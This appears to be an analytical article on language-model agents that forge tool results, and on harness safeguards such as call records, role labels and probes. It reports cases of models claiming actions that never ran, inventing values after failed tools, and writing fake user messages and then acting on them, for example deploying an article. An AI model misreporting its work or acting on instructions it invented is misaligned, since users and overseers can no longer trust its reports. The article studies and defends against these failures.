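The history Cyleux described for Command R kept the model's earlier answers but left out the tool calls and results, so the model had no text markers to copy. It copied the pattern of a question followed directly by an answer, and Cyleux noticed when it stopped calling tools. Another user asked for a solution, but nobody in the discussion offered one.

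Cavale's agent had a similar history before the markers were added, with statements about finished work but not the corresponding tool calls. The two accounts suggest that removing text markers would not be enough if the history still lacked the calls and results.

### Calls converted to text

Pi, the coding agent whose malformed calls Ronacher investigated, ran into the same problem when users switched models during a conversation. Claude's calls lack the thought signature that Gemini 3 requires, so Pi rewrote them as text, such as "[Tool Call: bash]" followed by the arguments. In some sessions, Gemini 3 reportedly began writing calls in this format instead of making them.

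A January 2026 session log on Traces shows how Pi's maintainer, badlogic, dealt with it. Another developer, ferologics, had proposed omitting the unsigned calls and their results. badlogic objected that Gemini would then have no record of which tools had run or what they had returned. He kept the text and labeled it as historical context from a different model, with the instruction "Do not mimic this format - use proper function calling."

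The log contains little evidence that the instruction worked. In badlogic's test, Claude made one call and Gemini then had to make another. Gemini made a real call, but it had apparently done the same in an earlier run with the old wording. One example was probably not enough to trigger the copying, so the test couldn't show whether the new wording was better.

Some models copied the warning as well. CoClaw's *Model outputs '[Historical context]' / tool-call JSON instead of a normal reply*, a page on a third-party help site, describes bots that send users the whole note, including the instruction not to mimic it, while their tools fail to run. CoClaw attributes this to models poor at native function calling and recommends switching to a better one. That may explain why only some models do it, but they must have copied the wording from the history.

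In March 2026, pi-ai (2026), the library that Pi uses to communicate with models, stopped converting these calls to text. It now sends them as structured calls and uses Google's setting to skip the signature check.

A memory tool for coding agents went through a similar sequence. BYK (2026), in *use text blocks in recall follow-up to prevent tool leaking to client*, replaced structured calls to a `recall` tool with a short text marker indicating that a search was in progress, because the structured calls had let the model call the tool again at a point where the user's program didn't recognize it. A later change, *add anti-imitation instruction to recall tool description*, reports that the model sometimes wrote the marker instead of calling the tool. The fix was again an instruction not to write the marker.

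### A summary that misreports a real event

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a failure with a different cause. On July 11, 2026, the author used Claude Code to run a script that sent a series of queries to an external API. The first two, labeled A1 and A2, succeeded, and their results appeared in the terminal. A timeout then killed the process (exit code 143) before the script saved its results to a file.

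Claude Code's compaction summary listed A1 and A2 as completed and included their results. The first session had used Claude Opus 4.7. A new session with Opus 4.6 read the summary and treated both results as confirmed, as did a separate Claude chat when the author mentioned them. The author discovered the problem by opening the output file, which contained no successful entries.

In Cavale's agent and MiroFish, the model presented events or data that no tool had produced. Command R stopped using tools before making things up. In Claude Code, a tool had run and its output was real, but the summary misrepresented the status of the results by omitting that the process had died before saving anything. A search of the call record for the reported values would find them in the terminal output, so a check would also have to look at the exit code.

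The paper's claim that the results were "fabricated" is therefore too strong. The paper also doesn't explain why the output file listed 11 queries, all of which had failed with error 400, when the script had supposedly died before writing its results. These entries may belong to another run, in which case the file shows only that A1 and A2 were not saved there, not that they had failed.

The paper calls three other failures from the same two days structurally identical, but none involves a summary of a killed process. In one, a database synchronization had been failing silently for 20 days, and the model reported that it was working because no error appeared in its context. Better compaction would not have prevented this, because the model did not check.

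Other summaries contain invented information. In an example from *Slipstream* (2026), a summary replaced "Tom Thumb", an entity the agent had confirmed, with a made-up one. The agent then searched for the wrong entity and never returned to its original line of search.

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced failed agent runs back to the action that caused each failure. Excluding nine runs of a faulty task left 35 to analyze. In 29 of them, the agent had acted on a specific entry in a compaction summary. Of these entries, 22 had no support in any tool output, three contradicted the output, and four were supported.

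Not all of the unsupported entries are forged results, since a summary can also contain guesses and plans that don't claim to come from a tool. The analysis starts with failures, so it doesn't show how often agents act on an unsupported entry and still succeed. The 35 runs cover only ten scenarios, and some repeat the same mistake. Counting each failure pattern once per scenario leaves 19 cases, 15 of which still follow a summary entry.

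### Can a model reproduce any safeguard?

Cavale concludes that any safeguard in a format the model can generate becomes a pattern it can learn to reproduce. Pi, BYK's memory tool and Cavale's agent all support this for text markers. An instruction not to copy a marker offers weak protection because the model can copy the instruction too, as bots did when they repeated Pi's warning.

However, copying is not inevitable. Gemini made a proper call in badlogic's short test, and Cavale's agent failed only in long sessions. Cavale also includes special tokens among the signals a model can reproduce. A model can generate Harmony's start token, but it cannot generate Mistral's token for opening a tool result if the serving software bans it, however many examples the history contains.

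A model may also be able to imitate a safeguard without producing a valid one. If the harness attaches a random code to each result and keeps the code in its call record, the model can still invent a code or repeat an old one, but the harness can check whether the code belongs to that result. A model that later reads the transcript without the record can't distinguish a valid code from an invented one.

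Cavale also concludes that structural records can't be faked through language alone. This is true of a record that the harness writes only when it runs a tool. But the article describes tool calls as a channel separate from the model's text output, although the parser builds them from text the model wrote. A structured call shows only that the model requested something, not that the tool ran or succeeded.

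| Signal | Can the model produce it? | What a check can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Text that lists the tools used | Yes | Nothing about which tools ran |
| Random code attached to a result | It can copy or invent one | Whether the code belongs to that result |
| Structured tool call | Yes | That the model requested the tool |
| Gemini's thought signature | Not as ordinary text | That the call came from Gemini, if the API checks it |
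| Entry in the call record | No, if only the harness writes to it | Which tool ran, how it ended and what it returned |

Google's thought signature is a safeguard that the model can't reproduce in prose, but it covers only the tool call, so it wouldn't identify an invented result. No structural record stops a model from writing "issue #377 is now closed" in its answer.

Models can also copy structured history. JetBrains' *When Tool Calling Becomes an Addiction* (2025) describes an agent, built with the company's Koog framework, whose history contained more than 100 messages full of tool calls. When the harness asked for a summary, the model wrote another tool call, even though the request offered no tools. A stray tool call is easier to handle than a false report such as "Done", because the harness can recognize the call and refuse to run it, while the false report looks like a finished job.

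JetBrains put the whole history inside one user message as plain text, which got the model to summarize it instead of continuing the conversation. Plain text was useful here because the model wasn't supposed to call any tools. When the agent resumed work, it read the summary and began exploring the project from scratch.

### Storing calls and results

The most direct fix is to return each result in the tool role or the API's result field. If a conversation began with another provider, the harness can translate the old calls into the new provider's structure, as pi-ai now does. The harness still has to encode each result's contents so that a marker written as text doesn't become a reserved token.

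When the history grows too long, the harness should keep each result with its call. indepth.dev's *context assembly strategies* recommends preserving these relationships and lists ways to save space:

- replace an old output with a shorter one or with a reference to the stored original
- cut a long output and mark where the cut was made
- remove old turns, perhaps keeping the original task.

Truncating a tool result leaves the tool's original text in the result field. If another model summarizes the result instead, the field contains model-written text, which the harness should label as a summary. When the harness removes an old turn, it is probably safest to remove the call, the result and the answer together. If only the answer remains, the history has the same pattern that preceded the failures with Command R.

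The pair should include how the tool ended. For the killed script, a summary could read, "A1 and A2 appeared in the terminal. The process ended with exit code 143, and no file was checked." *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* recommends keeping the exit code with the output and, if it isn't zero, either rechecking the saved files or marking the results as unconfirmed. Checking the files is more reliable than checking the exit code, since a program can end with exit code zero without saving what it should.

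The harness should also keep forged results out of the next prompt. In MiroFish, the harness could have discarded everything after the call, including the invented `tool_result` block, then run the tool and added only the real result. A harness that allows several calls in one response would have to keep all of them and cut at the first result marker. In Cavale's agent, the harness could have deleted any marker the model wrote and added markers only from the call record. The model might still have written false markers, but they wouldn't have accumulated in the prompt as examples.

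The same applies to text a harness stores outside the conversation. BYK's memory tool saved its search markers along with the rest of the text, and later searches returned the old markers as top results. The fix, *strip recall marker text from temporal storage to prevent FTS echo*, removed the markers from the search index.

A harness can remove a forged tool result from the prompt but keep it in the log for developers to study. OpenClaw, an agent harness, keeps failed attempts in an append-only transcript. Before the next request, it leaves out failed tool calls that have no completed result and keeps the completed ones. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, likewise shortens only what the model sees and keeps all the original messages, according to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*.

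Compaction summaries need a separate check because a model usually writes them and can mix tool output with its own inferences. The agent Hermes puts a notice before each summary telling the model to treat it as background, not as instructions, but the notice doesn't identify which parts came from a tool. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* splits the summary into entries, retrieves the relevant tool output for each one and asks a model to judge whether the output supports it. That model can make mistakes, but it works from the original output, which is no longer in the agent's context.

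It isn't clear how much a better compaction method would improve an agent's performance. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compared five methods with four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on three benchmarks of long tasks. No method consistently beat a plain summary written by the agent itself, even when the harness saved the complete earlier context to a file. The file helps only if the agent opens it, and an agent that relies on its summary has little reason to. The tasks may also depend too little on earlier details to show a difference between methods, as the title suggests.

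## Invented results under native function calling

Even when a harness keeps every call and result in its native field, the model can invent a result in its reasoning or answer. Several experiments are relevant to how often this happens, but most count something slightly different from forged results.

### Skipped calls and unsupported claims

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), an ICML 2026 workshop paper, tested 19 models on 1,000 questions about finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Of these questions, 750 require a tool, and the other 250 test whether models can answer without one. The harness offers the tools through the API and lets the model decide whether to call them.

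The tools are stubs, and for the 750 questions they return values that contradict what a model is likely to have learned in training. Suppose a model learned a share price of $190, but the tool returns $240. The table shows how the benchmark would label four possible responses and how often each label occurred across the 750 questions.

| Response | Label | Range across the 19 models |
|---|---|---|
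| Calls the tool and answers $240 | Clean tool use | 47.3% to 86.3% |
| Answers without calling the tool | Skipped call | 11.8% to 28.5% |
| Calls the tool but answers $190 | Ignored result | 0.7% to 30.4% |
| Calls the tool, answers $240 and adds a filing date the tool didn't return | Fabricated output | 0.1% to 2.4% |

Invented additions were the rarest failure. Grok-4.3, which had the highest rate of clean tool use, made them on about 1 question in 750. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the worst model on this measure, made them on about 18 in 750. A program and two language models chose each label by majority vote, and their agreement on fabricated output was moderate (a kappa of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

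Most models rarely ignored a tool's result, but Llama-3.1-8B ignored it on 30.4% of the questions. It also called a tool on 98.4% of the questions that needed none, so frequent calling doesn't mean that a model uses what the tool returns. Ignored results were most common in finance, perhaps because models use remembered prices instead of the tool's. A simple check against the call record would miss these cases.

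Soni's harness first gives the model the question and the tools. If the model writes a valid call, the harness runs the stub and inserts the return as a tool message. The harness then forbids further calls and asks for the final answer. If a model tried to write its own tool result after a call, the serving software would presumably cut it off or the harness would leave it out, and no label would record the attempt. The benchmark measures skipped calls and unsupported claims, so its low fabrication rates aren't evidence that models rarely try to forge a tool message.

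When a model skips a tool call, its answer contains a forged result only if it presents a value as coming from a tool. An answer of $190 from memory is wrong, but it may contain no claim of a lookup. Soni's labels don't separate these cases. In Gurram's runs without a tool call, a language model judge found a fabricated result in 29 of 120 for GPT-4o-mini and 28 of 30 for GPT-4.1-mini. Two models that skip calls equally often could therefore differ greatly in how often they invent results, so a developer can't estimate one rate from the other.

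Soni left two other models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, out of the main results because neither made a valid call on any question that needed one. In several answers, the models still forged results in prose by giving plausible values and attributing them to a tool, with "Per" followed by the tool's name. The parser may have missed some of mistral-7b's calls, so glm-4-9b is the clearer case. The prompt told every model how to format its answer, which may have encouraged the "Per" wording.

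### Small samples on LessWrong

*Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests directly for false claims of tool use. Its author ran 148 trials on five open-weight models through Groq's free API. In one test, the models were asked about things such as the current weather in Tokyo, sometimes with tools and sometimes without. The author searched the answers for phrases such as "I searched" and compared them with the calls the models had made. In another test, the system prompt restricted when the model could use a tool.

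In the post's table of results, Qwen3 32B and Llama 4 Scout both made false claims in 16.7% of trials, Llama 4 Maverick in 7.1%, and Llama 3.1 8B and Kimi K2 in none. For false claims, then, the table doesn't support the post's summary that Qwen3 failed both tests badly while the Llama models and Kimi K2 passed.

Qwen3 did stand out in the other test, where it called a search tool despite an instruction never to do so. The call was real, not forged. Qwen3 violated the instructions in 8.3% of trials overall, which could be one trial in twelve.

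Each condition had only 6 to 14 trials. A rate of 16.7% could be one trial in six or two in twelve, and 7.1% is presumably one in fourteen. Even a perfect score is weak evidence with so few trials. If a model makes false claims at a true rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in 14 trials is

(1 − p)^14,

which is still about 5% when *p* is 19%. With six trials, the same reasoning allows a true rate of about 39%. The test is too small to show that any of the five models is more honest than another.

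In the post's main example, Qwen3 was asked for Apple's current share price but had no tools. It wrote in its reasoning that it needed a tool named `get_stock_price` and that the tool was available, then answered $193.67 without making a call. Given the same question without tools, Llama 4 replied that it couldn't access current market data.

None of the barriers could have stopped Qwen3's answer. The request contained no tools, and the model wrote no tool call, so the software had no call at which to end generation. The model invented a tool in its reasoning, but the invented price appeared only in the answer, stated plainly with no mention of a tool. A search for phrases like "I searched" could easily miss such a statement, so the post's rates may be too low. The example shows what can happen when a developer offers no suitable tool, but it doesn't show how often models invent results when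 they have one.

### The same model with native and prompted calls

A direct test of native function calling would give one model the same tasks in both formats and count the forged results in each. Three studies compare the formats on the same models, but none reports forged results for both.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MCPVerse*, tested models on 250 tasks with real tools, such as map and flight services. Because some APIs limit the number of tools in a request, the researchers also put the tool definitions in the system prompt and had the model write its calls as text. The prompt included an instruction not to make up the tools' responses.

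In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) asked small open-weight models 504 multiple-choice questions about molecules in five different wordings and recorded how often each model called a tool that would give it the answer. Gurram also counted Qwen2.5-14B's tool calls in both formats.

| Study | Model | Measure | Prompted | Native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
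| Gurram | Qwen2.5-14B | Runs with a tool call | 61% | 93.5% |
| Gurram | Qwen2.5-14B | Runs with a fabricated result | At least 17% | Not reported |
| Modrzejewski and Radzikowski | Qwen3-8B | Molecule questions with a call | 84% | 100% |
| Modrzejewski and Radzikowski | Llama-3.1-8B | Molecule questions with a call | 89% | 100% |
| Modrzejewski and Radzikowski | Mistral-Small-24B | Molecule questions with a call | 90% | 100% |
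| Lei and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Tasks solved with only the necessary tools | 35.6% | 62.3% |
| Lei and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Tasks solved with more than 220 tools | 15.1% | 62.4% |
| Lei and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Hallucination, often fabricated tool responses | Over 70% | Not reported |

The result for Claude Sonnet 4 is the strongest evidence that the native format reduces forgery. Lei and colleagues attribute the fabricated responses to a mismatch between the call format in their prompt and the one in Claude's training. They don't say what the 70% is a share of and give no corresponding figure for native calls.

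The success rates give a rough upper limit on how many runs relied on invented results. The researchers designed the tasks to be unsolvable without tools, and Claude solved about 62% of them with native calls. If runs that rely on invented results normally fail, they make up at most about 38% of all runs, and many failures must have had other causes. The limit doesn't cover cases like MiroFish, where the model also receives the real result and can still solve the task.

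With only the necessary tools available, nine other models solved about as many tasks with prompted calls as with native ones, within five percentage points. GPT-5, for example, solved 68.3% with prompted calls and 68.1% with native ones. With more than 220 tools, four of the five other models tested both ways did worse with prompted calls. They may have invented more results, or they may have chosen the wrong tools from the long list.

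The other two studies suggest an indirect benefit, since a model that calls the tool has less need to invent its result. In an example from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, Qwen3-8B called the tool and answered correctly under four of five wordings. Under the remaining one, it tried to count a molecule's atoms in prose instead, ran out of space and chose the wrong answer.

The researchers also got this improvement by rewriting the tool description and keeping the plain-text calls. Qwen3-8B then called the tool on 97% of the questions and Llama-3.1-8B on all of them. With the native format, calling could still be inconsistent. On questions about financial tables, Mistral-Small-24B's rate of native calls ranged from 28% to 90%, depending on the wording. Clear instructions may therefore account for part of the benefit in the molecule test.

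Filtering can also remove complete forged tool messages from a dataset before anyone counts them. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset for detecting hallucinations in tool-based answers, gives each model a real call and its result, mostly through the native chat template, and asks for the final answer. It excludes "role-play continuations", presumably outputs in which the model goes on to write another participant's message. This exclusion makes sense for a dataset of answers, but it would also remove any tool message forged in such a continuation.

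### Real calls without usable results

A model can also invent a value after a real call if the tool returns nothing it can use. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 questions about data in fictional internal systems, such as the balance of a bank account. They forced the model to call a tool and always returned an unusable result. Their main experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 688 questions that the tool should have been able to answer, according to its description.

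The way the tool reported its failure made the largest difference. When the result had the status "error", because of a timeout or a server fault, the model never gave a dishonest answer under the main prompt. When the status was "ok" but the value was unusable, the rate of dishonest answers was 45.3% for redacted values, 23.3% for corrupted ones, 8.1% for empty results and 3.5% for truncated ones. The average across all eight types of failure was 14.1%.

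Not all of these are forged results. Sethi and colleagues also count an answer as dishonest if the model repeats a corrupted value as though it were valid, or refuses with a false excuse. A model that reports an account balance of "#Zx!!" because the tool returned that value has copied a bad result without inventing one. The rate for empty results is probably a better guide to invention, because there is no value to copy. It corresponds to about seven answers out of 86, some of which may have treated missing data as zero.

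Developers can reduce fabrication by changing the prompt. Sethi and colleagues added an instruction to begin each answer with a line stating whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED, and the overall fabrication rate fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. The model writes this line itself, so it doesn't prove what the tool returned, but it was still a useful signal. More than 99% of answers marked FAILED were honest, while the model fabricated in nearly half of the answers that omitted the line.

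None of the nine agent frameworks the researchers examined includes instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails. With the standard prompt of one of them, CrewAI, 24.7% of answers were dishonest, although the researchers tested it with a somewhat different procedure. The results also suggest a fix outside the prompt, which is to have the harness label empty or unreadable tool results as errors before the model reads them. A larger Gemini model labeled the answers in the study, and the researchers checked only a small sample of its labels against a human's judgment. The difference between "ok" and "error" is large enough that this limited check probably doesn't change the conclusion.

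### Cancelled and missing calls in Claude Code

Claude Code can create the same kind of gap when it runs several calls in parallel. If one call fails, Claude Code may cancel the others and return empty results or cancellation notices for them. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) summarizes bug reports in which Claude Opus 4.8 then made up the missing output. In one report, the model also invented an instruction from the user. In another, it began describing results before the parallel tasks had finished.

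The page describes the invented outputs only in general terms, such as a plausible command result or a note that the work was done, so it is unclear whether the model imitated the format of a tool result or claimed success in prose. The page's explanation, that the model reconstructs an ambiguous turn instead of reporting the gap, is a hypothesis. It fits the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, in which models invented values after empty results but not after clear errors. That experiment included no Claude models, however. A harness could therefore return an explicit error for every cancelled call.

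As of June 3, 2026, the two main bug reports had 15 and 11 reactions from other users. The problem therefore interested more than one person, but these counts don't measure how often it occurs. Users can react without having seen the fault, and nobody knows how many cancelled batches ended without an invented result. The page also advertises a paid handbook about such failures, so its author has some interest in presenting them as common.

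The same developer describes further cases in a blog post, *Two unrelated Claude Code Opus 4.8 failures hit the same week* (Yurukusa, 2026). Yurukusa reports that when a user asked for flight prices, Opus 4.8 answered $891 per person before the search had returned. The actual price was about $645, so the invented price was about 38% too high, not roughly double as Yurukusa claims. In some cases, the model reportedly acknowledged the habit, promised to stop and did it again in its next turn.

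As in MiroFish, the tool did run, so a check for a matching call would pass once the result arrived. The post doesn't show whether the model wrote the price before the call, after it or between several calls. A stop token at the end of the turn would not help if the price came earlier in the same turn.

Other reports in the post involve no tool call. On June 10, a user found no `tool_use` block in a session's raw log for a call that the model said it had made. Two days later, another user reported that the model claimed to have edited files and created a software release on GitHub, again without any matching calls in the log. These are false claims in prose, like the claim about the closed issue from Cavale's agent.

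### Corrupted call tags

In another Opus 4.8 fault, the model wrote its tool calls incorrectly. edhiblemeer's *Claude Code (Opus 4.8) Silently Corrupts All Tool Calls* describes long sessions in Japanese in which the opening tags of the calls turned into stray words such as "count" or "court". The arguments then appeared in the chat as ordinary text. The connection to the tools still worked, but Claude Code no longer recognized the calls.

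Once the fault began, every later call failed in the same way. edhiblemeer believes the model was copying the corrupted calls in its history, and the recovery steps support this explanation. Returning to a point before the first corrupted call or replacing the history with a summary fixed the problem, and restoring the full history brought it back. These are one user's observations, without counts, but they are better evidence than a model's account of its own behavior because they show what happened when the history changed. In Cavale's agent, replacing the history with summaries had the opposite effect, because the summaries gave the model false examples to copy.

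According to the post, the model continued as if its failed calls had succeeded. In this one user's account, a call that the parser missed led to a false claim. The user doesn't quote the model's claims, so they may have been invented results or only general statements that a task was complete.

A bug report that the post cites describes similar conditions, including Windows, a long session and arguments with non-English characters. The user suspects that the fault affects many Japanese users who don't report it in English. That is possible, but the post gives no count. It also can't show whether the Japanese text caused the fault or was just present in the sessions where the user saw it.

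### Shell commands that Gemini didn't send

A Gemini user found a similar mismatch between what the model reported and what the application ran. *Critical "Execution Hallucination" in Gemini API Shell-Tool Integration*, a post by TrentTompkins on Google's developer forum, describes an application that let Gemini run commands on a Windows computer. When asked to open the calculator, the model called the tool, the application logged the command, and the calculator opened. For more complex commands, such as database updates, the model planned the command in its reasoning and reported success to the user, but the application logged no call.

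TrentTompkins showed the model the logs over several rounds, and it eventually wrote that it was "hallucinating the execution and result" and described a gap between its intention and its action. This is weak evidence about the cause, because the user had already proposed much the same explanation and nothing in the post suggests that the model could inspect its own earlier processing.

The application's log shows only that no command reached the tool. The model may never have written a call, as TrentTompkins believes, or it may have written a malformed one that the API or the application's software dropped. The commands that failed contained more text and punctuation than the one that opened the calculator, which would make a formatting error more likely. The raw API responses would help distinguish these explanations, but the post doesn't include them.

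### What each barrier caught

| Report | What held | What got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled parallel calls, Opus 4.8 | The API kept the model's text apart from the real results | Invented output in the model's own message |
| Flight prices, Opus 4.8 | The search returned the real price separately | An invented price in prose, before the result arrived |
| Missing calls, Opus 4.8 | The log contained no matching call | Prose claims about completed work |
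| Corrupted tags, Opus 4.8 | Claude Code didn't run malformed calls | Apparent claims of success after the calls failed |
| Shell commands, Gemini | The application's log contained no command | Prose claims that the commands had succeeded |

None of these reports describes invented text entering a result field, so the model's text and the tool's output seem to have stayed separate, although only the reports with logs provide direct evidence. In each case, the model's answer could still mislead a user who read nothing else.

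Token bans don't affect claims in prose, and stop tokens could have done little in most of these cases. When the model wrote no call but claimed a command had run, there was no call for generation to stop after. After a cancelled batch, generation had already stopped correctly, and the model invented the output in its next turn.

The reports also contain no example of a complete tool message written with genuine reserved tokens. Users of commercial APIs would be unlikely to see one, because the API returns parsed blocks instead of the original tokens. A provider that keeps its models' raw output could count such messages, including those its software discards.

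### Later versions

Users who switched from Opus 4.8 back to Opus 4.7 reported that the invented results disappeared or became much rarer. Yurukusa recommends the switch but has no controlled test of it. As of June 12, 2026, users were still reporting these failures on new versions of Claude Code, and Yurukusa had found no announcement of a fix. A similar bug report about corrupted tags in Opus 4.7 was closed as fixed, so Anthropic may be able to fix the newer fault too. None of these reports covers a Claude model later than Opus 4.8.

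Someone on Google's forum replied that Gemini 1.5 is deprecated and that the current API no longer supports it. They asked TrentTompkins to repeat the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3.0 Pro, but the thread contains no answer. TrentTompkins may have named the wrong model in the post, since the API no longer offered Gemini 1.5.

The published measurements are also of limited help with newer models, since none of the rates above comes from Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Most of the tests use short tasks, while some of the Opus 4.8 faults appeared in long sessions or after cancelled calls. A developer could test a current model under those conditions by making one call in a parallel batch fail, returning empty results for the others, and comparing the model's next answer with the call record. Repeating the test with explicit errors instead of empty results would show whether it matters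 how the harness reports a cancellation.

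## Whether models keep track of who wrote what

The output that Opus 4.8 invented for cancelled calls apparently stayed in the model's messages. On its next turn, the model could in principle have identified that output as its own text rather than a tool's. A role label makes this possible only if the model represents the label itself, not just the style of the text under it. Most of the evidence on this comes from user messages, which models also sometimes write themselves.

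### Messages the user never sent

In *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a LessWrong post, Edward James Young describes Claude Code monitoring training runs on its own in a loop. Between checks, the model sometimes wrote a message beginning with "Human:" and then acted on it. Some of these messages asked it to change how it monitored the runs, and it did. Young saw this with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 but gives no count.

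A comment under the post includes an excerpt from a late March session with Opus 4.6. The model asked whether it should commit its changes (save them to the project's history) and update the project's instruction file. A notice appeared that a background agent had finished an experiment, followed by a message that agreed to both proposals and specified a new default setting. The model started reading a file, and the user interrupted to say that they hadn't typed the message. The message has the same bullet as the model's other output, while the user's objection has a different symbol, so Claude Code seems to have displayed the message as the model's own text.

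The developer Gareth Dwyer saw the same behavior in January. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking Claude for the five worst typos in a draft article. The model listed them and then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the article with the typos. When Dwyer asked about this, the model replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

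In Dwyer's other case, the model asked whether to rerun an incomplete search for cheap flights and then answered its own question as if it were the user. It thanked itself, said the results were enough, and promised to check the remaining routes by hand on Skyscanner.

In the typo case, the model wrote an instruction in the user's voice and later attributed it to Dwyer, even though the whole conversation was in its context. A model that made the same attribution error with tool results would treat results it had forged as real data.

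### Harness or model?

Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, attributes the problem to the harness: Claude Code labels some of the model's internal reasoning as user messages, which would explain why the model is so confident that the user wrote them. An update to the article casts doubt on this explanation. Other people had reported similar behavior in other interfaces and with other models, and it seemed to happen more often when a conversation was near the context window limit.

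A labeling error would explain the confident denial but not the wording, because neither "Please deploy" nor a promise to check Skyscanner reads like reasoning. Some model must have written those sentences in the user's voice. "Please deploy" could have been an instruction to a subagent (a second model that does part of the work), and Dwyer noticed Claude using subagents more at the time. But that wouldn't explain the Skyscanner message, which contains no instruction.

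Harnesses do mislabel messages, however. According to an Anthropic release note, Claude Code had been treating scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic messages from other programs) as keyboard input. Since the fix, they can no longer approve a pending action in auto mode. The note doesn't mention text written by the model.

Both faults appeared together in Cursor, a code editor with its own harness. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* (2026), a user describes a session with Opus 4.7 in which the agent offered options A, B and C. A message choosing B then appeared, complete with "Human:" and a date and time, although the user had sent nothing. Cursor's support staff confirmed two bugs:

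- Cursor's client sometimes asked the model to continue an interrupted response when the response was already complete.
- The model repeated parts of the prompt's structure in its output, including "Human:" and the tag that Cursor puts around a user's question. Cursor had not escaped these tags, so the output could look like a real user message.

Cursor later reported that the false requests to continue had become much less common, but it was still tracking the fake user messages, so fixing the client had evidently not been enough.

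A harness that labels all of the model's text correctly could still lead the model to write the user's turn. Anthropic's developer guide *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains that Claude treats a user message as coming from the end user, and recommends putting the harness's own notices, such as a change to a file or a shrinking token budget, in messages with the system role. In the March excerpt, the notice about the background agent appeared just before the invented agreement. If Claude Code sent that notice under the user role, the model had asked a question and then received a user message that didn't answer it, so it may have filled in the answer itself. This is a guess, because the excerpt doesn't show the roles.

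*role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) reports one developer's count of 17,305 user-role events in 88 Claude Code threads, of which 86.7% were plainly not typed by a person. That figure can exaggerate how often Claude Code's own text appears under the user role, because 14,960 of the events contained tool results, which Anthropic's API returns under the user role in blocks of their own type. Only 49 of the other 2,345 events had other signs of text inserted by the harness, though the developer's filter looked for just a few tags and may have missed some.

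Claude Code may have changed its practice since then. In *Normalize Claude Code system messages*, a proposed change to vLLM, Syraxius reports that newer versions of Claude Code send system-role messages in the middle of a conversation. vLLM had rejected them because it accepted only the user and assistant roles there. Syraxius doesn't say what the messages contain, but sending them mid-conversation fits Anthropic's advice.

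Training alone can also make a model write user turns. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of finding hidden behaviors in models, trained some of its test models with KTO, which learns from responses marked as good or bad. Some of the good responses contained an invented user reply by mistake. The resulting models often followed their answer with a user reply, typically a reaction to that answer. A check flagged this in 66.3% of the worst model's responses. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, the figure was 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false positives. The untrained base model never did this.

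The pattern closely resembles Dwyer's cases, and it appeared without a coding harness. It doesn't show that Anthropic's training data has a similar flaw, because a model could also learn to write in the user's voice legitimately, for example by instructing subagents.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have explained the self-written messages publicly. Its most detailed account of problems in Claude Code from that period, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers a lower default for reasoning effort, an instruction to be brief that made coding worse, and a bug that removed the model's earlier reasoning on every turn. Only the bug could plausibly confuse a model about what it had said. It affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 from March 26 to April 10, so it could have contributed to the late March session, but not to Dwyer's cases from January or the reports about Opus 4.7, which Anthropic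 released on April 16.

A developer could settle the question for a given session by recording the traffic between Claude Code and the API. The session log alone might repeat a labeling error, because the harness writes it.

| Invented message in the model's raw output? | Its role in the next request | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Assistant | The model wrote it, and the harness labeled it correctly |
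| Yes | User | The model wrote it, and the harness mislabeled it |
| No | User | The harness took it from somewhere else |

The developer could then send the same history to the API many times without Claude Code. If the model still answered its own questions as the user, the error could occur without a fault in how the harness handles the model's output. To test attribution separately, the developer could put the invented sentence in an assistant message in half the runs and a user message in the rest, then ask the model who wrote it. A model that uses the role label would change its answer when the label changed. If it named the user in both cases, it would be relying on something else, such as style.

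None of the published reports includes such a recording. The model probably wrote at least some of the messages, judging by their wording and the cases in other software. This evidence doesn't establish whether "Ha, no that was your message!" came from misreading a correct history or from accurately reading a mislabeled one.

### Measuring roles inside a model

With open-weight models, researchers can look for a token's role in the model's internal state. As a model reads a sequence, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called its hidden state. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built classifiers called role probes, which use a simple formula to predict a token's role from its hidden state.

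Real conversations would make poor training data for a probe. User messages usually look like questions, and reasoning usually looks like analysis, so a probe could learn the style and ignore the tags. Ye and colleagues removed the connection in four steps:

1. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text, each 1,024 tokens long, that weren't written as conversation.
2. They put every passage inside the tags of each of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. This gave 1,250 sequences in which the wording had no connection to the role.
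3. They ran the sequences through the model and collected the hidden states of the passages, leaving out the tag tokens.
4. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier to recover the role.

For a hidden state *h*, the classifier calculates the probability of each role *r* as

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / (the sum of exp(w_s · h + b_s) over all roles *s*),

where training sets the weights w and the constants b. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role a token's Userness, and use Toolness, Assistantness and CoTness (for chain of thought, or reasoning) in the same way. Some models place their reasoning inside the assistant's message, so the researchers added random filler text to keep the probe from learning a token's position instead of its role.

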